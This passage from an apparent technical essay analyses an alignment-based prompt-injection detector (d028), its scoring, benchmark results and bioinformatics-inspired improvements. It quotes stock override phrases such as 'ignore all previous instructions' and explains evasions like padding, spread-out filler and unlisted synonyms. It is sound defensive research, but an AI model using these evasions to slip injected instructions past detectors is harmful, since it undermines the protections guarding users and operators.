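| Edit to a four-word phrase | Points out of 12 | Score | Above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Last word replaced by an unrecognised word | 9 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Four synonyms | 8 | 0.67 | Yes |
| One inner word deleted | 8 | 0.67 | Yes |
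| Four synonyms and one inserted word | 7 | 0.58 | No |
| Two words replaced by unrecognised words | 6 at most | 0.50 at most | No |

The limit excludes the preprint's example of a padded attack, which keeps all four words of "ignore all previous instructions" but adds three filler words after the first and two after the second. The example scores 7 out of 12, or 0.58, so d028 would miss it if that phrase were the only one in the library.

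A similar phrase in the library could still catch the padded prompt. The padding leaves "the previous instructions" unbroken, so "ignore the previous instructions" would match on its last three words and score 9 out of 12, or 0.75. Storing several versions of a phrase can thus make up for strict scoring, though each version adds work and another chance of a false match. Removing common words before the comparison, as the blog post describes, would help even more, because all five filler words are common.

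The position of the padding matters as well as its length. If ten words are inserted between the first and second words of a four-word phrase, an alignment that includes them loses ten points. A local alignment can leave out the first word instead, which loses only three points and gives a score of 0.75. If the ten words are inserted in the middle of the phrase, there are two matched words on either side, and neither half can score more than 0.50.

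Ignoring a mismatched first or last word can cause false alarms, because attack phrases often begin with the verb that makes them an attack. "Please summarise all previous instructions" scores 0.75 against "ignore all previous instructions", even though "summarise" makes the request harmless. LiteLLM's check had the same fault. Comparing whole words does not fix it, because the verb is only one of the template's four words. A detector could give the verb more weight or require it to match.

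Munirathinam plans to reduce false alarms by raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.63. If the program divides scores in the way assumed here, this would change nothing for phrases of five words or fewer, because only longer phrases can score between the two thresholds. Scores rise in whole points, so a four-word phrase can score 7/12 (0.58) or 8/12 (0.67) but nothing in between. Munirathinam's example phrases have three or four words, so any improvement for them would have to come from the other planned change, which is to give less credit for words in the "show" and "reveal" group.

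Another weakness is that the matrix is public, so an attacker who has read it can choose synonyms that none of its groups contain.

### Making long gaps cheaper

d028 charges the same for every inserted word, so a filler clause of six words costs six times as much as a single word. Attackers can add a clause as easily as a word. Biologists met the same problem, because a single mutation can insert or remove many letters of DNA at once. They usually charge more for starting a gap than for extending it, a scheme known as an affine gap penalty. If the first missing word costs *o* and each further word costs *e*, a gap of *k* words costs

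*o* + (*k* − 1) *e*

Suppose *o* is 1 and *e* is 0.2. The penalties for the two gaps in the preprint's padded example are then 1.4 and 1.2 points instead of 3 and 2. The score rises from 7 to 9.4 out of 12, or 0.78, which is well above the threshold.

But lower gap penalties also make it easier to connect unrelated words. The harmless sentence "You can ignore all of these error messages if they appear while the installer is still reading the previous instructions" contains all four words of the attack phrase in order, with 14 other words between "all" and "previous". Under d028's rules, only one half of the phrase can match, and the score is 0.50. With the lower penalties, all four words match for 12 − 3.6 = 8.4 points, or 0.70, and the program flags the sentence.

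With these values, the four words could match across a gap of up to 19 words in the middle of the phrase. A larger *e*, or a fixed limit on gap length, would reduce the false matches but also bring back some of the original problem. Affine penalties don't help against filler that the attacker spreads out one word at a time, because every word starts a new gap. Munirathinam didn't test affine penalties, so it is unknown how these effects would balance on real prompts.

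The calculation also becomes more complicated. To know whether a gap is new or continues an earlier one, the program needs two extra grids, one for gaps in each sequence. Osamu Gotoh published this method in 1982:

*E*(*i*, *j*) = max{ *H*(*i*, *j*−1) − *o*, *E*(*i*, *j*−1) − *e* }

*G*(*i*, *j*) = max{ *H*(*i*−1, *j*) − *o*, *G*(*i*−1, *j*) − *e* }

*H*(*i*, *j*) = max{ 0, *H*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ), *E*(*i*, *j*), *G*(*i*, *j*) }

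*E* is the best score for an alignment that ends with an extra word in the prompt, and *G* is the best score for one that ends with a word missing from it. For both, the program either starts a gap or extends one. It computes three numbers per cell instead of one, so the work grows by a constant factor.

### Whole templates and chance matches

A detector could use the same algorithm with whole jailbreak templates instead of short phrases. Under d028's rules, a 400-word template scores 1,200 points against itself. A 30-word payload in the middle would take off only 30 points, and the attacker could put a filler word between every two words of the template without the score falling below 0.67. An attacker who only replaced words would have to swap at least 120 of them, or 30% of the template, for unrecognised words to escape detection, since each replacement takes off at most 4 points and the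 total loss has to reach 480.

However, dividing by the template's full score can make the detector miss partial copies. If an attacker copies 200 consecutive words and drops the rest, the prompt scores about 600 out of 1,200, or 0.50, and the detector lets it through, even though two unrelated texts would hardly ever share 200 consecutive words. For a long template, the number of points is better evidence of copying than the share of the template that matched.

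Biologists usually judge a match by how surprising it is. Frith, in *A simple method for finding related sequences*, describes the usual aim as finding an alignment that unrelated sequences would be unlikely to have. A standard formula estimates how many matches with a score of at least *S* would occur by chance between random sequences of lengths *m* and *n*:

*E* = *K m n* e^(−*λS*)

Here *E* is the expected number of matches, not the grid *E* above. *K* and *λ* depend on the scoring rules and on how common each word or letter is. The formula has been proved for alignments without gaps, and biologists estimate its constants by simulation when they allow gaps. Each extra point of score divides the expected number by a fixed factor, so chance could not plausibly explain 200 matching words in a row.

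The formula also shows a problem with using one threshold for every prompt. A document twice as long has about twice as many places where the same phrase could match by accident. d028 applies its limit of 0.6 to both one-line questions and long reports, so it should produce more false alarms per document on long texts. Stock expressions make English less random than the formula assumes, so a defender would have to measure the false-alarm rate on harmless documents of different lengths.

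### Running time and the BLAST shortcut

Aligning a template of *m* words with a prompt of *n* words takes *m* × *n* cells, so doubling both lengths quadruples the work. An average jailbreak of 555 tokens has roughly 415 English words, and comparing a prompt of that length with 76 equally long templates takes about 13 million cells. The character-by-character version needed about half a billion.

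The short phrases of d028 need less computation. Munirathinam reports in the blog post that checking a 500-token prompt against all 187 sequences takes less than 5 milliseconds. If the sequences have about four words each, the full grids would contain about 370,000 cells, and the program would have to fill about 75 million cells a second. The detector is written in plain Python, which is normally much slower than that, so either the program skips most of the comparisons or the timing comes from easier cases. The standard settings also limit the library to 200 templates, which leaves room for only 13 more.

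The program can skip some comparisons without losing any match that the full calculation would find. No word contributes more than 3 points, so a phrase can exceed the threshold of 0.6 only if more than 60% of its words, or their synonyms, occur in the prompt. For a four-word phrase, that means at least three words. The program can check this with a quick lookup before it builds a grid.

BLAST, the standard program for searching large biological databases, skips much more but gives up that guarantee. Stephen Altschul and colleagues introduced it in *Basic Local Alignment Search Tool* (1990). The program first cuts the query sequence into short overlapping pieces, typically three amino acids each for proteins. It adds other pieces that would score highly against them in the substitution matrix, then searches the database for all these pieces, called seeds. It extends the match from each seed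 in both directions and stops when the score falls too far below the best so far. BLAST therefore never runs a full alignment on most of the database.

A prompt detector could do the same with pairs of neighbouring words. It would replace each word with the label of its synonym group, so that "sprinkle" and "water" count as the same, and index the pairs in the template library. It would then align a new prompt only with templates that share a pair with it, and only around that pair. The index would have to leave out very common pairs such as "of the", because almost every template contains them.

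This shortcut works well for long templates. If an attacker replaces one word in five at random in a 400-word template, about 255 of its 399 pairs of neighbouring words should remain intact, and one uncommon pair is enough to start an alignment. The shortcut is less reliable for short phrases. Adding one filler word in each of the three gaps of a four-word phrase breaks every pair, so the shortcut finds nothing, although full alignment would give the phrase 9 points out of 12. A detector that stores both could use full alignment for its short phrases and seeds for its long templates.

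## How much does alignment catch, and how many harmless prompts does it stop?

Munirathinam measured what d028 adds to prompt-shield by running the package's 26 pattern detectors on six datasets, then running them again with d028 on. The machine-learning classifier stayed off both times, so any difference comes from d028. Munirathinam did not test alignment without the synonym table, or the synonym table with a simple word count in place of alignment, so the results don't separate the effect of alignment from that of the synonym table.

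### Results on six datasets

| Dataset | Attacks flagged, patterns only | Attacks flagged, with d028 | Harmless flagged, patterns only | Harmless flagged, with d028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| NotInject | none in set | none in set | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | none in set | none in set |
| AgentHarm | 44 of 176 | 44 of 176 | 56 of 176 | 56 of 176 |
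| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
| Synthetic documents | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The deepset result is the strongest. Most attacks in that dataset are reworded, the kind the synonym table is meant to catch, and recall rose from 1.7% to 23.3% with no false alarms. Still, 46 of the 60 attacks got through. With so few samples, the true recall on attacks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 35%. The 56 harmless prompts are also too few to rule out a substantial false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts would have about an 11% chance of flagging none of the 56.

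The patterns already caught 97.8% of LLMail-Inject, a sample of entries to a Microsoft hacking challenge, so d028 could add little. Most of the entries contain a direct command to override earlier instructions. On AgentDojo, d028 caught one more attack but raised three more false alarms, which lowered F1 from 0.540 to 0.537.

AgentHarm tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. Its prompts mostly don't try to override anything, so d028 made no difference. The patterns did worse than chance there, flagging more harmless prompts than harmful ones. Munirathinam explains that they react to administrative vocabulary, which appears in both harmful and harmless prompts.

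In deepset, LLMail-Inject and AgentDojo together, d028 caught 16 of the 99 injections that the patterns missed. Across all five public datasets, it added 13 false alarms among 668 harmless prompts. But 13 of the 16 catches came from deepset and 10 of the 13 false alarms came from NotInject, so a different choice of datasets could have made d028 look much better or much worse.

The perfect score on the synthetic documents proves little, because Munirathinam wrote them knowing what the detectors measure. The 30 attacks combine five payload styles with six document templates, so the six attacks that the patterns missed could be one style repeated in every template. In that case, d028's whole improvement came from detecting that one style.

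### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

NotInject is a set of 339 harmless sentences designed to cause false alarms. To build it, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, ranked words by frequency in a collection of prompt injections and in a collection of ordinary prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the injections. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. The model then wrote 113 sentences with one of the remaining trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked the results.

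Switching on d028 raised the false positive rate on the NotInject sentences from 0.9% to 3.8%. Ordinary traffic has fewer trigger words, so its rate may well be lower. However, Li and Liu warn that NotInject may underestimate false alarms in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

Munirathinam blames the synonym groups, which let a harmless verb such as "show" and a noun such as "instructions" together produce a match. The preprint's example, "show me the instructions for a chemistry demonstration", would match three of the four words in a stored phrase such as "show me your instructions" and score 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Yet the prompt-shield documentation lists "show me the instructions for assembling this furniture" among the sentences d028 correctly lets through. A local alignment should give both sentences the same score unless the words after "for" affect it. Perhaps the two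 examples come from different versions of the program, or Munirathinam made one up as an illustration.

The same documentation reports how several trained classifiers performed on these two datasets. Munirathinam has not rerun that comparison with d028 switched on, but readers can compare the counts with those from the ablation.

| Detector | Attacks flagged, deepset | Harmless flagged, NotInject |
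|---|---|---|
| 26 pattern detectors | 1 of 60 | 3 of 339 |
| The same with d028 | 14 of 60 | 13 of 339 |
| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | 8 of 60 | 15 of 339 |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 22 of 60 | 147 of 339 |
| Deepset DeBERTa v3 | 59 of 60 | 242 of 339 |

On these figures, the patterns with d028 caught slightly more attacks than Meta's classifier and raised slightly fewer false alarms, without a trained model. ProtectAI's classifier caught 50% more attacks but raised eleven times as many false alarms. The near-perfect result of 59 came from a model made by the company that published the test set, so it is probably weak evidence of how well the model catches other attacks.

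Li and Liu's own test agrees with these numbers for ProtectAI's classifier but not for Deepset's. They report 56.64% accuracy for ProtectAI's classifier on NotInject, which works out to exactly 147 false alarms. For Deepset's model, their figure implies 321 false alarms, while Munirathinam counted 242.

The documentation also reports that prompt-shield, with its own classifier switched on, caught 22 of 60 attacks on deepset, the same number as ProtectAI's model, which prompt-shield uses as its classifier. On NotInject, however, it lists only 3 false alarms for prompt-shield, the same as for the patterns alone. The package probably ran with the classifier on for deepset and off for NotInject, so it isn't safe to treat the two figures as the performance of one detector.

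Newer models raise fewer false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces a guard model called LLaDA-Guard. In its tests, LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 339 sentences, while Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged five each. Granite flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. Munirathinam doesn't break down d028's false alarms by number of trigger words, but they may also be concentrated among the sentences with more of them, since alignment needs several matching words in order.

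A detector that wrongly flags few NotInject sentences is useful only if it also catches attacks. In Li and Liu's test, LlamaGuard3 wrongly flagged one NotInject sentence but recognised only 28% of the injections in two other datasets.

### Fifty business documents

After the synthetic test, Munirathinam built a second set of 50 documents to check whether the results held on less convenient text. The set has ten each of emails, meeting notes, wiki pages, incident reports and specifications. Thirty documents contain an injection written in the same polite business tone as the surrounding text, and 20 are harmless. A program generated them all from templates. The test was held out, meaning Munirathinam had not used these documents to set the detectors' thresholds.

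The combined package, again without its classifier, caught 22 of the 30 attacks and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents.

| Kind of attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Sending data to an outsider | 6 of 6 |
| Giving the model a new role | 6 of 6 |
| Misusing a tool | 6 of 6 |
| Overriding instructions | 3 of 6 |
| Extracting the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) | 1 of 6 |

These results don't isolate the effect of alignment. The package included the patterns, d028, and d027, which is a detector that looks for abrupt changes in writing style. Munirathinam tested d027 separately, and it caught none of the 30 attacks, although it had scored perfectly on the synthetic set. The 22 catches must therefore have come from the patterns and d028, but Munirathinam did not run the package without d028, so it's unclear how many of them depended on it.

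The breakdown does show, though, that d028 missed at least eight attacks of kinds it was meant to recognise. Munirathinam wrote its synonym table for override commands, requests for the system prompt and attempts to change the model's role. The package did worst on two of those three kinds, catching 4 of 12 attacks, and d028 may not have caught all four.

The false alarms look less damaging for alignment. Alone, d027 flagged two harmless documents, both wiki pages, and the full package also flagged two. They are probably the same two, in which case d028 raised no false alarms here.

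All of these counts are small. The 30 injections come from only eight templates, so a score of 6 out of 6 may mean that the package recognised one or two wordings several times. Munirathinam wrote both the detector and the test. An independent test using documents written by people would be more convincing.

### Larger tests and replication

Munirathinam also ran the patterns without d028 on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks published by other researchers, far more attacks than in the ablation. Munirathinam argues that d028 would add little there, because the attacks in two of the benchmarks, InjecAgent and part of Garak, are mostly hidden in realistic documents and tool outputs instead of using override commands.

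That argument doesn't cover all the attacks. Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models, also includes 1,536 attacks that do use override language, and the patterns missed 318 of them. Running d028 on those 318 would have tested it on the kind of attack it was designed for, with a much larger sample than deepset's 60.

On its own, d028 flagged 19 of 20 override commands, but Munirathinam had picked those as attacks it was known to recognise. It flagged only 8 of 20 short override commands that Munirathinam had written to evade d027. Neither set is large or representative enough to give a reliable estimate of recall, and the gap between 95% and 40% shows that the result depends heavily on how the attacks are chosen.

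As of October 2026, there was no known peer-reviewed version or independent replication of the preprint. Replication would take little effort because the code is public and the main comparison runs in about four minutes. The documentation includes an invitation for other researchers to try the techniques on their own data.

None of these tests used long jailbreak templates, so the better results that d028's scoring rules suggest for whole templates remain untested.

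### Why harmless text scores high

A harmless prompt can match an attack phrase because the two use the same words. People asking for help with software write about instructions, systems, rules and prompts, and they ask the model to show, ignore or skip things. Each word added to a synonym group makes these false matches more likely, because ordinary sentences can contain that word too.

Long prompts and large libraries create more opportunities for accidental matches. The detector keeps the best score it finds, so a single accidental match anywhere in a document is enough to raise a flag. The earlier formula for the expected number of chance matches, *E* = *K m n* e^(−*λS*), which biologists call the Karlin–Altschul formula, also applies to searches of a whole database. SequenceServer's *BLAST E-values* explains that *n* is then the combined length of everything stored. For d028, *n* would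 be the number of words in all 187 phrases and *m* the number of words in the prompt. Doubling either would double *E*. In practice, adding near-copies of existing phrases should raise *E* by less, because they tend to match the same text.

The chance of at least one accidental match is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*E*)

Suppose a harmless 20-word question has an *E* of 0.03, or about a 3% chance of a false alarm. A harmless 400-word document would then have an *E* of 0.6 and a 45% chance of one. The effect seems weaker in practice, since d028 flagged at most two of the 20 harmless business documents. But those documents came from a few templates, and real ones vary more.

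### How much each matching word counts

The constant *λ*, which sets how quickly chance matches become rarer as the score rises, is the positive solution of

Σ *p*ᵢ *q*ⱼ e^(*λs*ᵢⱼ) = 1

where *p*ᵢ is the frequency of word *i* in the phrases, *q*ⱼ is the frequency of word *j* in prompts, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the score for matching them. The sum covers every possible pair of words.

A simplified version shows what shared vocabulary does. Leave out synonyms and gaps, and let *p* be the chance that a random word from the phrases and a random word from the prompt are the same. With d028's scores of +3 and −1, the equation becomes

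*p* e^(3*λ*) + (1 − *p*) e^(−*λ*) = 1

If the words agree 1% of the time, *λ* is about 1.45, and each additional matching word makes a chance match about 77 times rarer. If they agree 10% of the time, *λ* falls to about 0.51, and each additional word makes a chance match only 4.6 times rarer. Three matching words are therefore much weaker evidence of an attack in a prompt about system instructions than in one about gardening.

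### Why the formula fails for ordinary language

The formula holds only under certain conditions, which Korf, in *Local Alignment Statistics*, sets out for biology students:

- At least one pair must have a positive score.
- The average score of a random pair must be negative.
- The sequences must be infinitely long.
- Letters must occur independently of one another, with the same probabilities throughout.
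- The alignment must have no gaps.

d028 meets the first two conditions with any ordinary vocabulary, because most pairs of words don't match and score −1. It breaks the other three. Biologists can work around two of these. For short sequences, Korf describes a correction that subtracts the expected length of a chance alignment from the length of each sequence. That works for a protein of several hundred amino acids, but a phrase of four words has hardly anything to subtract from. For gaps, NCBI's *The Statistics of PSI-BLAST Scores*, from the American government centre that maintains BLAST, reports that computer experiments strongly suggest the best scores still follow an extreme value distribution, the bell-like curve with a long upper tail that the formula for *P* describes. Those experiments used proteins, so they don't establish the same for English.

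Independence is the hardest condition to repair. Korf notes that it fails even for genomes and proteins, because they contain many repeats. In English it fails in almost every sentence. Suppose "the" makes up one word in 20, "previous" one in 5,000 and "instructions" one in 10,000. If writers chose each word independently, "the previous instructions" would begin at one position in a billion, and a 400-word prompt would contain it by chance about four times in ten million. But people write those three words together when they refer back to a recipe or a manual, and d028 would flag them if its library held "ignore the previous instructions".

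A defender who relied on the formula would therefore expect far too few false alarms. It would be safer to run the detector on harmless prompts, record the best score for each, and set a higher threshold for longer prompts. Biologists can measure chance matches in a similar way, by comparing real sequences that are known to be unrelated, according to NCBI's *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores*.

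### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

False alarms can far outnumber real catches when attacks are rare, as in the earlier example of a service that receives a million prompts. *PromptShield* (2025), a paper about an unrelated detector with a similar name, argues that existing detectors could not get their false positive rates low enough for real use.

In a million prompts to the same service, 1,000 would be attacks. With the 23.3% recall from deepset, the patterns and d028 would catch 233 of them. With the 3.8% false positive rate from NotInject, they would also flag about 38,000 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Only about one flagged prompt in 164 would be an attack, which is six times the rate among all prompts.

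The two rates come from different datasets, so this is an illustration and not a measurement of d028's precision. d028 raised no false alarms on deepset's own harmless prompts, while NotInject's sentences were written to contain suspicious words. Rates measured on one dataset often don't carry over to another. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a study of trained classifiers for malicious prompts, found that 28% of the classifiers' most important features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. d028 has no trained features, but its results also varied between datasets. It caught 22% of the attacks that the patterns missed on deepset, 9% on LLMail-Inject and 6% on AgentDojo.

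Lower false positive rates would change the picture, as the table shows for the same recall and the same million prompts.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 37,962 | 0.6% |
| 0.38% | 3,796 | 5.8% |
| 0.038% | 380 | 38% |

At the highest of these rates, a service could not reasonably block every flagged prompt. It could instead send them to a slower, more accurate check, which would need to examine only about 4% of the traffic. But the 767 attacks that the patterns and d028 missed would never reach that check.

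For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.023%, or one harmless prompt in 4,300. Showing a rate that low would take a much larger test than any of these. A detector would have to process about 13,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to establish it with 95% confidence, and the five public datasets in Munirathinam's ablation contain 668 harmless prompts.

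## Can one profile stand for a whole family of variants?

A detector that aligns a prompt with one template at a time needs a separate entry for every variant it should recognise. Biologists usually summarise a family of related proteins in a profile, which holds the probability of each amino acid at each position. They then compare a new sequence with the profile instead of with every member of the family.

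Profiles might suit jailbreaks too, since many are reworked copies of the same few texts. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), a paper on Meta's guardrail software, describes common jailbreak techniques as "explicit, repetitive, and pattern-rich". However, the detector it introduces for them is a trained classifier. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a jailbreak detector based on a profile HMM, the most developed kind of profile. The argument for building one is based on how profiles and related models have performed against spam and computer viruses.

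### Lining up the family

Before a program can count anything, it has to arrange the variants so that words with the same role fall in the same column, which is called a multiple alignment. Finding the best alignment is NP-complete, as Light, Daniels and colleagues note in *MuSAlS* (2026), a paper on aligning large biological datasets. No known method solves such problems quickly when the family is large.

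Programs therefore usually build up the alignment one sequence at a time. *Malware Detection Using Dynamic Birthmarks* (Vemparala, Di Troia and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical procedure. The program first aligns and scores every pair of sequences. It then uses high-scoring pairs to link all the sequences into one tree, starts the alignment with the best pair, and adds the other sequences along the branches. When adding a sequence requires a new gap in the one it joins, the program puts the same gap into every sequence already aligned.

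Ten variants form 45 pairs, nine of which make up the tree. Fifty variants of a 415-word template form 1,225 pairs, so the program would have to fill about 211 million cells, but only once, when the defender builds the profile.

Here are five invented variants of "water the green plants" after alignment:

| Variant | Position 1 | Position 2 | Extra | Extra | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
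| A | water | the | – | – | green | plants |
| B | water | the | small | – | green | plants |
| C | sprinkle | the | – | – | green | plants |
| D | water | the | tired | little | green | shrubs |
| E | water | – | – | – | green | plants |

Vemparala and colleagues treat a column as a regular position if no more than half of its entries are gaps. The column for "the" has one gap among its five entries, so it counts as a regular position, and variant E has a deletion there. The two columns after it are mostly gaps, so their words count as insertions.

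### A separate score for every position

A substitution matrix gives "sprinkle" the same score as a replacement for "water" wherever the two words meet. A profile has its own scores at each position:

*s*ⱼ(*w*) = log₂( *p*ⱼ(*w*) / *q*(*w*) )

Here *p*ⱼ(*w*) is the probability of word *w* at position *j* in the family, and *q*(*w*) is its frequency in ordinary text. The score is a log-odds in bits, so each additional bit doubles the odds in favour of the family.

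Five variants can't contain every word an attacker might choose. If probabilities came only from the raw counts, any word missing from a column would have a probability of zero, and a single new word would rule out a match. A pseudocount, a small imaginary count added to the real ones, prevents this. Vemparala and colleagues add one to the count of every symbol. In their four-symbol example, a symbol that fills all four entries of a column gets a probability of 5/8 instead of 4/4, and each of the others gets 1/8.

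This rule works badly with a large vocabulary. In the table above, all four variants with a word at position 2 have "the" there. With 10,000 possible words, adding one to each word's count would make the probability of "the" only 5/10,004. But "the" makes up about one word in 20 of ordinary English, so its score would be −6.6 bits, and the expected word would count as evidence against a match.

It works better to add one pseudocount in total and divide it among all words according to their ordinary frequency:

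*p*ⱼ(*w*) = ( *c*ⱼ(*w*) + *q*(*w*) ) / ( *N*ⱼ + 1 )

where *c*ⱼ(*w*) is the number of variants with word *w* at position *j*, and *N*ⱼ is the number with any word there. Suppose "the" has a frequency of one in 20 and every other word in the example a frequency of one in 10,000.

| Position | Word | Count | Probability | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | water | 4 of 5 | 0.667 | +12.7 |
| 1 | sprinkle | 1 of 5 | 0.167 | +10.7 |
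| 1 | polish (unseen) | 0 of 5 | 0.00002 | −2.6 |
| 2 | the | 4 of 4 | 0.810 | +4.0 |
| 3 | green | 5 of 5 | 0.833 | +13.0 |
| 4 | plants | 4 of 5 | 0.667 | +12.7 |
| 4 | shrubs | 1 of 5 | 0.167 | +10.7 |

Replacing "water" with the previously seen synonym "sprinkle" carries a penalty of 2 bits, compared with 15.3 bits for an unseen word. This doesn't require a handwritten synonym table. The scores also give "the" much less weight than "green".

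### Match, insert and delete states

These scores don't account for added or missing words. A profile HMM handles them with a hidden Markov model, which treats a text as the output of a system that moves between states an observer can't see. Each position in the profile has three states. The match state produces a word using the probabilities for that position, the insert state produces extra words after that position, and the delete state skips the position without producing a word.

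The alignment also gives the probability of each move between states. After "the", two variants go straight to "green", two insert something first, and none deletes "green". Adding one to each count gives probabilities of 3/7 for going on, 3/7 for inserting and 1/7 for deleting. After "green", all five variants go straight to the last word, so the probabilities are 6/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The add-one rule is reasonable here because there are only three possible moves.

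In this example the insert states produce words at their ordinary frequency, so the filler words themselves score zero and only the moves between states lower the score. One filler word lowers it by 1 bit between "the" and "green", where the family varies, and by 4.2 bits between "green" and "plants", where no variant has any filler. Each further filler word in either gap lowers it by another 1.6 bits, so three in the first gap lower the score as much as one in the second.

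This is an affine gap penalty like the one that lowers the penalty for long gaps in ordinary alignment, except that the penalty for opening a gap depends on the position and is calculated from counts. With more data, the penalties would differ more sharply between positions. If the family had 50 variants and none had padding between "green" and "plants", the penalty for opening a gap there would be 7.3 bits.

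The payload slot is an extreme case. Some generic templates have no payload, as Piet and colleagues point out. But if every variant in a family had a payload in the same place, with an average length of 30 words, the profile's penalty would be about 6.3 bits for a 30-word payload and about 7.8 bits for a 60-word one. d028 would penalize them by 30 and 60 points.

The next table gives the total scores of six prompts, leaving out the moves into and out of the phrase.

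| Prompt | Change | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Water the green plants | none | 40.1 |
| Sprinkle the green plants | seen synonym | 38.1 |
| Water the three very thirsty green plants | padding where the family varies | 36.0 |
| Water the green potted plants | padding where it doesn't | 36.0 |
| Water green plants | seen deletion | 35.0 |
| Polish the green plants | unseen word | 24.8 |

A threshold of 30 bits would accept the original and the first four edited copies but reject "polish". If its library held the original phrase, d028 would flag "polish", because the last three words alone score 0.75. Rejecting "polish" is right if the new verb makes the sentence harmless, but wrong if the attacker has found a synonym that no earlier variant used.

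A profile can also recognise combinations of edits that no stored variant contains. "Sprinkle the small green shrubs" takes its verb from variant C, its extra word from B and its noun from D. It scores 35.1 bits, 5 fewer than the original's 40.1. Under d028's scoring rules without the synonym table, its best score against any of the five variants would be 0.67, compared with 1.00 for an exact copy.

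A score of 40 bits nominally means the phrase is about a trillion times more likely under the profile than in ordinary text. Like the Karlin–Altschul formula, this figure assumes people choose each word independently, so a defender would still have to set the threshold by testing harmless prompts.

### The best path and the sum of all paths

A prompt can pass through the states in many ways. The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable path, using a grid much like Smith and Waterman's. For a match at position *j*, it computes

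*M*(*i*, *j*) = *s*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) + max{ *M*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *t*₁, *I*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *t*₂, *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *t*₃ }

where *x*ᵢ is word *i* of the prompt. *M*, *I* and *D* are the best scores for paths that end in a match, insert or delete state, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the logarithms of the probabilities of moving from each of those states to the match. Similar formulas fill the grids for insertions and deletions. The scores in the table of six prompts are Viterbi scores. As with ordinary alignment, following the choices back shows which words matched and which were padding.

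The forward algorithm adds the probabilities of all paths instead of keeping only the largest, so it gives the total probability that the profile would produce the prompt. The two scores differ when several paths are plausible. In "water the the green plants", either "the" could be the extra word, so the forward score is about 0.2 bits higher than the Viterbi score. The difference can be larger for a heavily edited prompt, which may have many almost equally good alignments.

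Neither algorithm lists the paths one by one. For an HMM with *N* states and a sequence of length *T*, Vemparala and colleagues say the forward algorithm needs about *N*²*T* multiplications, while the direct method needs more than 2*TN*ᵀ. With 13 states and 20 words, that is about 3,400 instead of more than 10²³. A profile HMM needs even fewer, because each state can be reached from only three others.

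### Spam patterns and disguised words

In 2004 IBM announced Chung-Kwei, a spam filter based on a technique for analysing genetic sequences. The patent application *Method and apparatus for the automatic identification of unsolicited e-mail messages (SPAM)* (Rigoutsos and Huynh, 2005) describes how it labels a new message using patterns associated with a database of known spam. The filter discarded patterns that also occurred in genuine mail. According to KDnuggets (2004), the algorithm could tolerate differences between DNA sequences that have the same function, which also helped it handle spam that replaced letters with symbols.

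SC Magazine's *IBM scientists decode the DNA of spam* reports that IBM trained the filter on 87,000 messages and tested it on 88,000 others, a mix of spam and normal email. It caught 96.5% of the spam and wrongly flagged one message in 6,000, a false positive rate of about 0.017%. If this means a single error among 6,000 genuine messages, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.09%. That is still far below the 3.8% measured for prompt-shield's patterns with d028 on NotInject, but NotInject's sentences, presumably unlike IBM's mail, were chosen to be difficult.

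Chung-Kwei stored many separate patterns without probabilities for each position, so it was not a profile HMM. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks would be a program that extracts recurring phrases from known attacks and drops those that also occur in harmless prompts. This filtering would remove an opening such as "show me the", which contributes to d028's false alarms.

Lee and Ng, in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, used an HMM to restore disguised words. Its 110,919 states represent the letters of 45,475 dictionary words, arranged as a tree so that words with the same beginning share states. The model accounts for an inserted character by staying in the same state, and for a missing one by changing state without producing a character. It estimates how likely one character is to replace another from features such as how similar they look and sound, so it can recognise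 a replacement that never occurred in its training data of only 160 lines of spam.

The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most likely original text. On a separate test of 606 lines, it correctly restored 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8%. It also damaged some ordinary words that were missing from the dictionary, turning "dieting" into "editing" and "panasonic" into "pan sonic". Adding states for unknown words raised accuracy on all words from 94.5% to 95.6% but lowered accuracy on disguised words from 93.8% to 92.0%.

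The model processed 240 characters a second, so an average jailbreak of about 2,600 characters would have taken 11 seconds on the computers of the time. Lee, Jeong and Choi thought the model had too many states for practical use, so in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* they merged states that produce characters with the same probabilities.

Lee and Ng's model cleans text rather than recognising families of messages, but one of their experiments compared probabilities as a log-odds score does. They built one HMM for disguised email and another for normal email, and labelled each text according to which model gave it the higher probability. The labels were right 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler classifier that counted features such as unknown words. A jailbreak detector could compare a family's profile with a model of harmless prompts that use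 similar vocabulary, instead of with a model of ordinary text. Common phrases such as "the previous instructions" would then raise a prompt's score less, though nobody appears to have tested this on prompts.

### Viruses that rewrite their own code

A metamorphic virus changes its code from one copy to the next but still does the same thing. It may insert instructions that have no effect, replace instructions with equivalents, or reorder its subroutines. These edits resemble padding, synonyms and reordering in a jailbreak.

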